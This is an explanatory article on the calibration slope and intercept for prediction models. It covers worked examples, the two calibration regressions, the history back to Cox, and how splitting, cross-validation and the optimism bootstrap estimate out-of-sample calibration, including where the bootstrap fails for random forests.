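# Calibration slope and intercept: measuring the reliability of predicted probabilities, and where the measures fail for machine-learning classifiers

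## What the calibration slope and intercept measure

The calibration slope and calibration intercept measure how well a model's predicted probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. The slope shows whether the predictions are spread too widely or too narrowly, and the intercept shows whether they are too high or too low on average. Both come mainly from medical statistics, where researchers use them to check models that estimate a patient's risk of disease or death. The same calculation works for any prediction model, meaning any statistical or machine-learned rule that gives each case a probability of a yes/no outcome. Statisticians call the "yes" outcome the event.

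An algorithm fits a prediction model to training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. Unseen data are cases that were not used in the fit. Any set of training cases contains chance patterns as well as real ones, and a model that overfits has learned some of the chance patterns, so it predicts those cases better than it will predict new ones. The slope and intercept are normally calculated from predictions for unseen cases, because users want to know how far to trust the next prediction.

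### Ranking cases and getting the probabilities right

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 100 have a mild finding on a scan and 100 have a severe one. The disease is present in 10 of the mild cases and 40 of the severe ones. Model A predicts a 10% probability of disease for every mild case and 40% for every severe case. Model B predicts 1% and 4%.

Both models rank the patients in the same order, so they have the same discrimination, which is how well predictions rank events above non-events. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a random patient with the event has a higher prediction than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. Both models have an AUC of 0.70. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the event occurs, and only Model A is calibrated. Model B's probabilities add up to 5 cases of disease, but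 50 occurred. A model can also be calibrated without discriminating between patients. If a model gave all 200 patients a probability of 25%, it would match the frequency of disease, since a quarter of them are ill, but its AUC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but a surgeon who relied on the new probabilities would decide against extensive surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk.

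Models with similar discrimination can differ in calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, in *Calibration*, cite a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham discriminated slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. If treatment were offered from a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

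### The two regressions

The calibration slope and intercept are defined on the log-odds scale. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.20 at 90% and about −2.20 at 10%. Log-odds can take any value, whereas a straight line on the probability scale, though simpler, could produce corrected probabilities below 0 or above 1, as Harrell and Lee point out in *Using Logistic Model Calibration to Assess the Quality of Probability Predictions*.

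The first regression takes the outcomes Y (1 for an event, 0 otherwise) and explains them by a single covariate, the log-odds of the model's own predictions:

logit P(Y = 1) = α + b · logit(p)

The coefficient b is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1. If b is below 1, the predictions are over-confident (too close to 0 and 1), and if it is above 1, they are under-confident (too close to the average risk). The intercept α is called the joint intercept here because the regression estimates it together with b.

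The second regression holds the slope at 1 and estimates one number only:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + logit(p)

This a is the calibration intercept. Its ideal value is 0, and a positive value means the predictions are too low on average. In software, the analyst enters logit(p) as an "offset", a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1.

Maximum likelihood supplies the estimates: the fit picks the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. Write L for logit(p), y for a case's outcome, and q for the probability that the first regression assigns to the case, so that logit(q) = α + bL. The log-likelihood is the sum over all cases of y(α + bL) − ln(1 + e^(α + bL)). Its derivatives with respect to α and b must both be zero at the maximum, which gives two estimating equations:

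Σ (y − q) = 0

Σ L · (y − q) = 0

*Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (Takano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two conditions in population form. Under the first condition, the residuals y − q sum to zero, so the fitted probabilities add up to the number of events. Under the second, the residuals also sum to zero when weighted by the regression's covariate, L = logit(p), rather than by p itself, so they have no linear trend left across the predicted log-odds.

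With the slope held at 1, only the first equation remains, with logit(q) = a + L. At a = 0, q equals p, so a = 0 is the solution exactly when the original predictions add up to the number of events. If more events occurred than predicted, a has to be positive to raise the total, so the sign of a always gives the direction of the average error.

Suppose Model C predicts a 5% risk for the mild cases and 45% for the severe cases among the 200 patients. These predictions imply 5 and 45 events, but 10 and 40 occurred, so the residuals total +5 in the mild group and −5 in the severe group. They cancel, so a = 0. Weighted by the predicted log-odds, they sum to 5 × (−2.94) + (−5) × (−0.20) ≈ −13.7. This sum is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to b at α = 0 and b = 1. Because it is negative, the fit improves as b drops below 1. With only two distinct predictions, the regression line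 can match both observed frequencies exactly, which gives b = 0.65 and α = −0.27.

### Two intercepts under one name

Model C has a calibration intercept of 0, so its predictions are right on average. Its joint intercept α is −0.27, and anyone who read α as the average error would wrongly conclude that the predictions are too high.

α is the height of the fitted line at a predicted log-odds of zero, which is a predicted probability of 50%. All of Model C's predictions are below 50%. When the line flattens from a slope of 1 to 0.65 while the predicted number of events still matches the observed number, it pivots among those predictions, so its height at 50% drops. If we count the healthy patients as the events instead, the predictions become 95% and 55% and α becomes +0.27, but the slope is still 0.65 and a is still 0.

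When the slope b is near 1, the joint intercept α is roughly a + (1 − b) · m, where a is the calibration intercept and m is the average predicted log-odds with each case weighted by p(1 − p). Rare events make m strongly negative, so a slope only slightly below 1 puts α well below zero. For example, Takano and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with 17 predictors to 2,188 heart-attack patients, of whom 135 died within 30 days. After correction for testing the model on its own training data, the slope was 0.901, the joint intercept −0.210 and the calibration intercept 0.000. These values imply an m of about −2.1, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 11%. Someone who mistook the −0.210 for the average error would cut every patient's predicted odds of death by 19%, although the predictions needed no correction on average. The two intercepts are equal when the slope is exactly 1, which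 may be why the difference so often goes unnoticed.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Takano and colleagues use "calibration intercept" for α and "calibration-in-the-large" for a, while Van Calster and colleagues use "calibration intercept" for a. The CRAN guide to the R package CalibrationCurves gives the two intercepts separate symbols. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) fits α and the slope together and then reads a negative α as overall overprediction, but that reading is safe only when the slope is 1. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, catalogued 82 major metrics and found the field's terminology and notation "somewhat inconsistent".

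The cleaner convention takes the slope from the free fit and the intercept from the fit with the slope held at 1. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study, uses this convention. Each patient's true risk is known in a simulation, so the regressions can use that risk as the response instead of the 0/1 outcome, which removes the outcomes' sampling noise from the result.

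### Reading the values as probabilities

A slope of 0.7 conveys little until it is turned back into probabilities. Undoing the logarithm in the first regression gives a rule for odds:

q / (1 − q) = e^α · (p / (1 − p))^b

The calibration model raises the predicted odds to the power of the slope, b, and multiplies the result by e^α, where α is the intercept. If α = 0 and b = 0.7, a predicted probability of 90%, which has odds of 9, is corrected to odds of 9^0.7 ≈ 4.66. The fitted event rate among cases with a predicted 90% is therefore about 82%. For a predicted 10%, it is about 18%. With b = 1.4, the correction moves probabilities away from 50%, and 90% becomes about 96%.

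The ADNEX model had a positive calibration intercept, 0.81, when Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women. Its predicted probabilities added up to about 353 malignancies, but 434 of the women had a malignant tumour. An intercept of 0.81 multiplies the predicted odds by e^0.81, or 2.25.

| Predicted probability | Slope 0.7, α = 0 | Slope 1.4, α = 0 | Slope 1, intercept 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
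| 1% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 18% | 4.4% | 20% |
| 30% | 36% | 23% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 70% | 64% | 77% | 84% |
| 90% | 82% | 96% | 95% |
| 99% | 96% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The 10% row matters for ADNEX because 10% is a commonly recommended threshold for choosing advanced surgery. In this group of women, a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk closer to 20%. ADNEX's measured slope was 0.93, close enough to 1 for the last column to be a fair guide. In that column, the same intercept of 0.81 adds about one percentage point to a prediction of 1% and 19 points to a prediction of 30%, which makes the intercept hard to explain to a clinician. Van Calster and colleagues find the ratio of observed to expected events more intuitive. For ADNEX it was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more malignancies than the model predicted.

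Predicted and corrected probabilities agree at a log-odds of α / (1 − b). In the two middle columns, this corresponds to a probability of 50% only because α is 0 there. For Model C, the probability is 31%, and predictions below it are too low while those above it are too high. For the heart-attack model, it is 11%. Over-confidence usually means that predictions are too far from the typical risk in the population, rather than too far from 50%. For example, a prediction of 20% can be over-confident if most patients have a risk of 5%.

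The intercept and slope vary independently, and Van Calster and colleagues call them the "height" and "width" of the predictions. The worked example in the CRAN guide, on synthetic data, has a slope of 0.82 and an intercept of 0.22, so its predictions are too extreme and somewhat low. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper reports a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04 for a model of obstructive coronary artery disease, which was developed at 18 European and American centres and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its predictions were even more over-extreme than the synthetic ones, but they were too high overall. With the slope held at 1, the predicted odds were nearly three times too high.

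### From Cox's "spread" to the calibration slope

The British statistician David Cox introduced the method in a 1958 article in *Biometrika*, "Two further applications of a model for binary regression". According to Harrell and Lee, he proposed using the logistic model to relate "subjective probabilities" to "objective probabilities". Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, found that the word "calibration" does not occur in the article. Cox called the slope a measure of "spread". With a slope above 1 the predicted probabilities "do not vary enough", and with a slope below 1 they "vary too much".

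Harrell and Lee brought Cox's regression into medical statistics in a manuscript written at Duke University in 1987. The standard check sorted predictions into groups and compared the predicted with the observed frequency in each. They were unhappy with it because the result could change with the choice of groups and the test was weak. With ten groups, a chi-square test on separate data has 9 degrees of freedom, so the statistic must reach 16.9 for significance at the 5% level, whereas a test of two parameters needs about 6. They called Cox's regression a "logistic calibration model" and used it to split the unreliability of a set of predictions into the part removed by correcting the intercept and the part removed by then correcting the slope. Later authors commonly cite Cox together with a 1993 paper by Miller and colleagues, as *Towards reliable predictive analytics* (2023) does.

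Nobody seems to know who first wrote "calibration slope". Stevens and Poppe suspect that the term came from recalibration, which means adjusting an old model to a new population by correcting its intercept and slope. Harrell and Lee's manuscript gives this some support, because it describes cases where no "slope calibration" is required, meaning a correction rather than a measurement. In chemistry and engineering the phrase has an older and different sense. Stevens and Poppe quote a glucose sensor with a calibration slope of 8.7 nanoamperes per millimole per litre, which is used to convert the sensor's reading into a concentration. The medical slope has no units, and Stevens and Poppe would prefer to drop the name.

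### Four levels of calibration

Cox's word suits the slope well, because spread is only one aspect of calibration. In 2016 Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, set out four levels, each stricter than the one before:

- Mean calibration: the average predicted probability equals the overall event rate.
- Weak calibration: the calibration intercept is 0 and the calibration slope is 1.
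- Moderate calibration: among cases with the same predicted probability, the event occurs at that rate, so that 25 in 100 cases with a prediction of 25% have it.
- Strong calibration: the predicted probability equals the event rate for every combination of predictor values.

The calibration intercept alone tests the first level. The intercept and slope together test the second, but they don't test any higher level. Model C passes the first level and fails the second.

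Van Calster and colleagues call this level of calibration "weak" for two reasons. First, two parameters can describe only a simple curve, so the slope and intercept can both be ideal while the predictions are wrong over part of their range. Second, a logistic regression fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood always reaches this level on its own training data, even when it leaves out an important interaction between predictors.

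They recommend moderate calibration as the practical goal. They prove that a moderately calibrated model never has a lower net benefit than treating everybody or treating nobody, which weak calibration doesn't guarantee. Net benefit is the number of patients rightly treated minus the number wrongly treated, with the second number weighted by the harm of unnecessary treatment.

"A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined: from utopia to empirical data" describes strong calibration, in which predictions match the event rate for every combination of predictor values, as utopian, and its simulations show why. They used four predictors with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations, and fitted a model of the correct form. With 10,000 patients to develop the model and another 10,000 to test it, the slope was 1.00 and the intercept −0.04, but the event rates for individual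 combinations still differed from the predictions. The two matched only when the simulation used 10 million patients for each step.

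## Getting predictions for cases the model has not seen

A logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood will have a calibration slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of exactly 0 on its training data, however poor the model is. Computing these values takes only a line or two of code, because the analyst already has predictions and outcomes for the training cases, but it doesn't test the model's calibration on new cases.

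### Why the training slope of a logistic regression is always 1

A logistic regression with k predictors gives each case the log-odds L = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ. Maximum likelihood gives one estimating equation for the intercept and one for each predictor:

Σ (y − p) = 0

Σ xⱼ · (y − p) = 0, for j = 1, …, k

Multiply the intercept's equation by β₀ and each predictor's equation by its own coefficient βⱼ, then add them all together. The multipliers of (y − p) add up to L, so

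Σ L · (y − p) = 0

This equation and Σ (y − p) = 0 are the estimating equations for the calibration regression with q equal to p, so α = 0 and b = 1 solve them. The log-likelihood has a single peak, so this is the only solution unless every prediction is the same. The calibration intercept a is also 0, because the predictions add up to the number of events.

The proof does not require the predictors to be related to the outcome. A regression of heart disease on the last digit of patients' phone numbers would also have a training slope of 1.

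Suppose a model is fitted by maximum likelihood to 20 patients, ten who carry a gene variant and ten who don't. The true risk of disease is 60% for carriers and 40% for non-carriers, but by chance seven carriers and three non-carriers fall ill. The model's predictions equal the observed frequencies, 70% and 30%, and its training slope is 1. Among new patients, the disease occurs at the true rates. The predicted log-odds are ±0.847 and the true ones are ±0.405, so the slope on new patients is 0.405 / 0.847 = 0.48. The model is badly over-confident, but the training slope doesn't show this because it would be 1 however over-confident the model was.

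### A ridge penalty pushes the training slope above 1

Ridge regression is a logistic regression that subtracts a penalty, (λ/2) · Σ βⱼ², from the log-likelihood. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero to limit overfitting, and λ sets its strength. The intercept normally carries no penalty, so the residuals still sum to zero and the calibration intercept on the training data is still 0. Each predictor's equation changes to

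Σ xⱼ · (y − p) = λβⱼ

Multiplying by the coefficients and adding up, as before, now gives

Σ L · (y − p) = λ · Σ βⱼ²

The right-hand side is positive unless every coefficient is zero. The left-hand side is the derivative of the calibration regression's log-likelihood with respect to b, taken at α = 0 and b = 1. The derivative with respect to α is zero at that point. Because the log-likelihood is concave, it must increase in the direction of its maximum, and from this point it increases only if b increases. The fitted slope must therefore be greater than 1. The same argument applies to the LASSO, which penalizes the absolute values |βⱼ| and sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Its right-hand side is λ · Σ |βⱼ|, which is also positive.

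In the gene example, with carriers coded as +1 and non-carriers as −1, a penalty of λ = 4.93 shrinks the predictions to 60% and 40%, which happen to be the true risks.

| Model | Predictions | Training slope | Slope on new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 70% and 30% | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Ridge, λ = 4.93 | 60% and 40% | 2.09 | 1.00 |

An analyst who chose between the models by their training slopes would pick the wrong one. The ridge model's predictions look far too moderate on the training data because shrinkage has moved them away from the chance pattern in those 20 patients.

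### A published slope of 1.000 that fell to 0.711

Some papers report the slope on the training data, often calling it the "apparent" slope. In *Development and internal validation of a risk prediction model*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would develop lymphoedema, a chronic swelling of the arm, after breast cancer surgery; 27 of their 234 patients did. On the training data, the slope was 1.000 and the intercept 0.000, which they took to suggest no obvious systematic over- or underestimation of risk. After a bootstrap correction, the slope was 0.711. At that slope, if two patients' predicted odds differ by a factor of 10, their actual odds differ by a factor of about 5.

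The AUC fell only from 0.964 to 0.954, so discrimination alone barely reflected the problem. Fan and colleagues describe the model as a Firth regression, a penalised method for data with few events. Firth's penalty normally moves both the training slope and the intercept away from their ideal values of exactly 1 and 0, which suggests that the reported values came from an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit.

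### Holding out part of the data

To learn how a model will perform on new cases, an analyst needs out-of-sample predictions, which are predictions for cases not used to fit or tune the model. Internal validation uses test cases from the same population as the training data, and external validation uses cases from another place, time or setting.

The simplest internal method is to set some cases aside at random before any modelling, fit the model on the rest, and apply it unchanged to the cases set aside. It works with any algorithm and needs only one fit. If a person appears in several rows, all of those rows have to go on the same side of the split, or the test cases won't really be new.

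Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for fitting the model, and fewer still for testing it. Frank Harrell, who co-wrote the 1987 manuscript on the logistic calibration model, objects to splitting samples of fewer than about 20,000 subjects, though he sets a lower limit where the predictors are strong (*Split-Sample Model Validation*, 2017). Below that limit, a second random split is likely to produce a noticeably different model and a different result. Some researchers who dislike the first result split again without reporting how many splits they tried. Others merge the two parts after the test and refit the model on all the data, which is sensible but leaves the final model untested. Harrell sees an advantage in splitting only when another researcher holds the test data.

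In *Validation in prediction research*, Steyerberg is less concerned about splitting very large data sets, which some might call "inefficient, but innocent". With more than 100,000 events and fewer than 100 predictors, Steyerberg considers the average optimism negligible. Optimism is the amount by which a model's performance on its training data exceeds its performance on new cases from the same population. Because the threshold is based on events rather than cases, a data set with millions of rows can fall well short of it.

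### Cross-validation: pool the predictions or average the slopes?

Ten-fold cross-validation gives every case one out-of-sample prediction. The analyst divides the data at random into ten parts, called folds, fits the model on nine of them, and predicts the cases in the tenth. The analyst repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, then fits the model for actual use on all the data.

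The analyst can get a calibration slope from the results by pooling all the predictions and fitting one calibration regression, or by fitting a separate regression in each fold and averaging the ten slopes. Averaging is common for measures such as R² (the share of variance explained), and *Describing, Resampling, Validating, and Simplifying the Model*, a chapter of Harrell's course notes, describes the procedure in that form. Averaging slopes is risky when events are scarce. The lymphoedema study had 27 events, so a pooled regression would use all 27, while each fold would contain only two or three. If all the events in a fold had higher predictions than every non-event in it, the slope for that fold would be infinite, and so would the average.

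Pooling also has a drawback, because it mixes predictions from models with slightly different intercepts. In an extreme case, 30 of 100 patients have the event and the model has no predictors, so it predicts the event rate of its training data. With leave-one-out cross-validation, a patient with the event gets a prediction of 29/99, or 29.3%, and a patient without it gets 30/99, or 30.3%. Every event then ranks below every non-event, which gives an AUC of 0 and a slope of minus infinity for a model that can't rank patients at all. Ten folds with three events each would remove the artefact, since every fold's model would predict 27/90, or 30%. Stratifying the folds by outcome in this way takes no extra effort and makes pooling the safer default for the slope. In a large data set with many events per fold, the two methods should give nearly the same answer.

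*Improvements on Cross-Validation* (Efron and Tibshirani, 1997) describes cross-validated error rates as nearly unbiased but often highly variable. With ten folds, the small remaining bias is pessimistic because each model is trained on only 90% of the data. Repeating the procedure with new random folds reduces the variability caused by how the data are divided. Harrell recommends about 100 repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, or 1,000 model fits, to match the precision of the bootstrap. The analyst should calculate the slope in each repeat and then average the slopes. Averaging each patient's 100 predictions first would measure the calibration of an ensemble of 100 models, whose predictions are less extreme than those of the single model that users will get.

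### The optimism-corrected bootstrap

Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, proposed a way to use all the data for both fitting and testing. Instead of testing the model on new cases, the method estimates the optimism and subtracts it. For the calibration slope it runs as follows:

1. Fit the model on all n cases and compute its training slope.
2. Draw n cases at random with replacement. In this bootstrap sample some cases appear several times and others not at all.
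3. Repeat the whole modelling process on the bootstrap sample and compute the new model's slope on that same sample.
4. Apply the new model, unchanged, to the original n cases and compute its slope there.
5. Take the slope from step 3 minus the slope from step 4 as one estimate of the optimism.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several hundred times and subtract the average optimism from the training slope.

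A bootstrap sample relates to the original data roughly as the original data relate to the population. The drop in performance when a model fitted to a bootstrap sample is tested on the original data therefore estimates the drop to expect when the real model is used on new cases from the population.

The calculation is simpler for a maximum-likelihood logistic regression. The slopes in steps 1 and 3 are always 1, so the corrected slope is the average slope of the bootstrap models on the original data. In the lymphoedema study that average was 0.711, so the optimism was 0.289.

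The figure of 0.711 may be too high. Fan and colleagues planned 1,000 bootstrap fits, but 162 did not converge and were excluded. Only one of the 27 patients with lymphoedema had had breast-conserving surgery, and a bootstrap sample misses any given patient about 37% of the time. Without that patient, nobody in the breast-conserving group has lymphoedema, and maximum likelihood drives the group's coefficient towards minus infinity. If this explains the missing fits, the average left out some of the most over-confident models.

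Harrell prefers the bootstrap to splitting for regression models. His *Bootstrap Confidence Limits for Bootstrap Overfitting-Corrected Model Performance* (2025) tested the bootstrap-corrected slope in a hard setting, with 5,000 simulated data sets of 200 cases and 15 predictors, only one of which had any effect. He fitted a logistic regression to each data set, ran 300 bootstrap resamples, and computed the model's true slope on 200,000 further cases. The corrected slope averaged 0.680 and the true slope 0.636. The slope on the training data would have been 1 every time, so the bootstrap removed about 88% of the error. The corrected AUC was also slightly high, at 0.713 against a true value of 0.702.

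Harrell limits this defence to regression models that the analyst specified in advance, or whose variable selection a computer can repeat in every resample. For extremely overfitted models, he accepts that the bootstrap underestimates the overfitting compared with 100 repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, though he thinks it still conveys "enough bad news". That view is reasonable for a regression with 15 coefficients, where the bootstrap estimates a true slope of 0.64 as 0.68, but it is much too optimistic for some other algorithms.

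### External data

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) define external validation in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* as testing a model on a relevant data set that its developers did not use. The analyst applies the model exactly as published, without refitting it. The new data must contain the outcome and every predictor in the model, with the predictors measured at the point when a doctor would use the model. A model for use before surgery, for instance, can't rely on anything recorded during the operation. The patients should also resemble those the model is meant for. UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so it can't show how a model performs in younger or older patients.

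Such a test examines whether the model's performance is reproducible when the new patients and setting resemble the original ones, and whether the model can be transported elsewhere when they differ. Internal validation also examines reproducibility. As an example, Riley and colleagues develop a model on the same 2,188 heart-attack patients from the western United States that Takano and colleagues used, and test it on the other 38,642 patients in the same clinical trial, 7.0% of whom died within 30 days. This is a fairly easy test of whether the model can be transported, because definitions and measurements match across the trial.

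External data are also the only serious test of the calibration intercept. A random split, cross-validation and the bootstrap all test a model on the population that supplied its training data. The event rate therefore differs only by chance, and the intercept is close to 0 for any model whose average prediction matches the event rate in its training data. The intercept may not be close to 0 in a hospital with sicker patients or better treatment.

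Harrell doubts that researchers should be surprised, or even disappointed, when a model from one country fails in another, since the failure just means that the country matters. He would rather include time and place in a single model and validate it with the bootstrap. This works for the places and times in the data, but a hospital that contributed no patients still has to check the model on its own patients.

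### Every step that uses the outcome belongs inside the resample

Besides fitting coefficients, developers usually screen candidate predictors and tune settings such as the ridge penalty λ. If they screen and tune on the full data and cross-validate only the final fit, the test cases have already influenced the model.

Suppose a researcher has data on 100 patients and 1,000 predictors, none of them related to the outcome. By chance, about ten predictors will have a correlation with the outcome stronger than 0.26 in either direction. The researcher keeps those ten and runs ten-fold cross-validation on them. The correlations persist, on average, in each held-out fold because the patients in that fold were used to select the predictors. The predictions therefore appear to work, and the calibration slope is positive although the true slope is 0. If the researcher had repeated the selection within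 each set of nine training folds, the ten predictors would have differed each time, and the apparent skill would have disappeared on the held-out patients.

*Prediction error estimation* compared resampling methods for small studies that select features from thousands of candidates. Error rates from the training data and from a simple split were seriously biased, while ten-fold cross-validation was among the least biased methods for all four classifiers tested.

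Tuning also has to be repeated each time the model is refitted. In nested cross-validation, the analyst chooses the settings by running an inner cross-validation within each set of nine folds, without using the held-out outer fold. With the bootstrap, tuning is part of step 3. Researchers understandably skip this, since ten-fold tuning over 12 settings in 300 resamples takes 36,000 fits. The random-forest study *A predictive model based on maternal immune-inflammatory markers for ARDS identification*, on severe respiratory failure in newborns, refitted its model in 500 bootstrap samples but kept the same six predictors and settings throughout. Its optimism estimate therefore accounts for fitting the final model but not for the search that led to it.

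### Why the optimism bootstrap fails for learners that memorise

The optimism bootstrap can fail for flexible learners, which are algorithms that can fit their training cases almost perfectly, such as random forests and large neural networks. It can fail even if the analyst repeats every step, because the original data in step 4 are not new to the bootstrap model. The chance that a given case is missing from a bootstrap sample of n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches e⁻¹, or 0.368, as n grows. About 63.2% of the original cases are therefore in the sample, so the model is tested largely on its own training data.

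The simplest learner that memorises is one-nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each new case the outcome of the most similar training case. Efron and Tibshirani discuss an example in which the outcomes are coin flips, unrelated to any predictor. Each training case is its own nearest neighbour, so accuracy is 1 on the training data but only 0.5 on new cases.

The optimism bootstrap then overestimates accuracy. A model built on a bootstrap sample has an accuracy of 1 on that sample. On the original data, it is right for the 63.2% of cases it has memorised and for half of the remaining 36.8%, so its accuracy is 0.632 + 0.184 = 0.816. The estimated optimism is 1 − 0.816 = 0.184, whereas the true optimism is 0.5. The corrected accuracy is therefore 1 − 0.184, or about 0.82. More generally, if a memorising classifier has accuracy t on new cases, its corrected accuracy is about 0.632 +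 0.368t, which can't fall below 0.632 even if the classifier gets every new case wrong.

In a regression with few coefficients, a single case changes the predictions only slightly, so it matters much less whether that case was in the bootstrap sample. This is why the method works tolerably well in Harrell's simulation but fails here.

For the calibration slope there may be nothing to correct in the first place. Let the nearest-neighbour rule predict 80% when the closest training case had the event and 20% when it didn't. On the training data every event has a prediction of 80% and every non-event 20%. The calibration regression then fits better and better as b grows, so the training slope is infinite. It is infinite in every bootstrap sample too, and the optimism formula ends in infinity minus infinity. (If the rule predicted 100% and 0% instead, even the log-odds would be infinite.)

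Averaging the slopes of the bootstrap models on the original data does not fix the method, although that average is the corrected slope for a maximum-likelihood regression. With coin-flip outcomes, the event occurs in 81.6% of the original cases with a prediction of 80% and in 18.4% of those with a prediction of 20%. The slope is therefore ln(0.816/0.184) / ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.49 / 1.39, or about 1.07, so the rule would look almost perfectly calibrated even though it is useless and its true slope is 0.

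Efron and Tibshirani examined a related method, the .632 estimator, which adds 0.368 times the training error to 0.632 times the error on cases outside the bootstrap sample. With coin flips this gives 0.632 × 0.5 = 0.316, again well below the true error of 0.5. Their improved version, the .632+ estimator, puts more weight on the left-out cases the more the model overfits. With coin flips it puts all the weight on those cases, so the estimate is 0.5, the true value.

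### Random forests and suicide risk

Jacobucci and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Inflated Prediction Performance*, noticed that many suicide prediction studies reporting an advantage for machine learning over linear models had used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, with the optimism bootstrap. This combination gave "highly inflated" estimates of performance in both a simulation and an empirical example. Once they validated the machine-learning models properly, the advantage over linear models disappeared. Their conclusion concerns predictive performance in general rather than calibration.

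Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, trained a random forest to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. They used 9,610,318 visits between 2009 and 2014 in seven American health systems. The model had over a hundred predictors, but suicide followed only 2,318 of the visits. They estimated its performance by five-fold cross-validation with pooled predictions and by an optimism bootstrap with 500 resamples, then compared both estimates with its performance on 3,754,137 visits from 2015 to 2017. Liao (2020), in *Comparing Internal Validation Methods for a Random Forest Prediction Model*, reports an earlier analysis of the same data, including the training AUC.

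| Source of the AUC | Coley and colleagues | Liao |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | not reported | 0.926 |
| Optimism bootstrap | 0.878 | 0.911 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Later visits | 0.811 | 0.811 |

In Liao's analysis, the bootstrap lowered the AUC by 0.015, while cross-validation lowered it by 0.094. In the published study, the 95% confidence interval for the bootstrap estimate (0.861 to 0.890) lies entirely above the interval for the later visits (0.768 to 0.849). Changes in patients and care over time could explain some of the gap, but they can't explain why cross-validation on the same development data came so much closer to the AUC for the later visits. The error would have mattered to clinics that flagged the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk. Based on the bootstrap, they would have expected to catch 47% of the visits followed by suicide, compared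 with 34% based on cross-validation. The actual figure was 39%.

The cross-validated AUC was also slightly inflated, because Coley and colleagues calculated it from the same predictions they had used to tune the model. In Liao's analysis, the 12 candidate settings had AUCs between 0.821 and 0.832, so choosing the best can't have inflated the result by much.

Coley and colleagues attribute the bootstrap's failure to the 63.2% overlap, but caution that they studied only one data set and one algorithm, and can't separate the effect of the random forest from that of the rare outcome, the sample size or the number of predictors. The optimism bootstrap can evidently fail even when a model doesn't memorise its training data perfectly. The forest was far from doing so, since in the setting that Liao selected, every final group of cases in a tree had to contain at least 100,000 visits.

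They measured AUC, sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value (the share of flagged visits that were followed by suicide), but not calibration slope or intercept. The suicide rate fell from 24 to 19 per 100,000 visits between the two periods. If the average prediction had stayed at the earlier rate, the calibration intercept on the later visits would have been about ln(19/24), or −0.23. Resampling the earlier visits could not have revealed this error.

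Testing each bootstrap model only on the cases outside its sample removes the overlap. *Machine learning-assisted prognostic model for mortality in ICU patients* applied this method to the slopes and intercepts of 11 models, including a random forest and a neural network. The study subtracted an "optimism", the training value minus the value on the left-out cases, from the training value. If the same training value is used both times, it cancels and leaves the slope on the left-out cases. Reporting that slope directly is simpler, and it is the only option when the training slope is infinite. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic because each model is trained on only about 63% of the distinct cases. Efron and Tibshirani cite calculations from Efron's 1983 paper showing that, for error rates, the estimate closely agrees with cross-validation that holds out half the data.

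## Fitting the slope and intercept and judging their precision

An analyst can estimate the calibration slope and intercept with two simple regressions, using predictions for unseen cases. Judging the precision of these estimates takes more care, as does handling predictions of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite.

### The procedure

1. Collect the predicted probability p and the outcome y for every unseen case.
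2. Convert each prediction to its log-odds, L, and plot a histogram of L.
3. Fit a logistic regression of y on L with a free intercept. The coefficient of L is the calibration slope, b.
4. Fit a second logistic regression with no covariates and with L as an offset. Its intercept is the calibration intercept, a.
5. Compute a 95% confidence interval for each number as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

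In pseudocode:

```
L = log(p / (1 - p))

free  = logistic_regression(y ~ L)
b     = free.coefficient[L]
b_interval = b ± 1.96 * free.standard_error[L]

fixed = logistic_regression(y ~ 1, offset = L)
a     = fixed.intercept
a_interval = a ± 1.96 * fixed.standard_error[intercept]
```

Both regressions should be ordinary maximum-likelihood fits. Some machine-learning libraries add a ridge penalty to logistic regression by default, which pulls b towards 0 and makes the predictions look more extreme than they are. The p-value that most software prints beside the slope can also mislead, because it tests whether b is 0. Testing whether b is 1 requires subtracting 1 from the estimate before dividing by the standard error.

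The histogram in step 2 is useful because the precision of the slope depends on how widely the predictions are spread. Riley and colleagues recommend showing it with the predictions' mean and standard deviation. For the 38,642 heart-attack patients in their validation data, the predicted log-odds had a mean of −3.52 and a standard deviation of 1.48.

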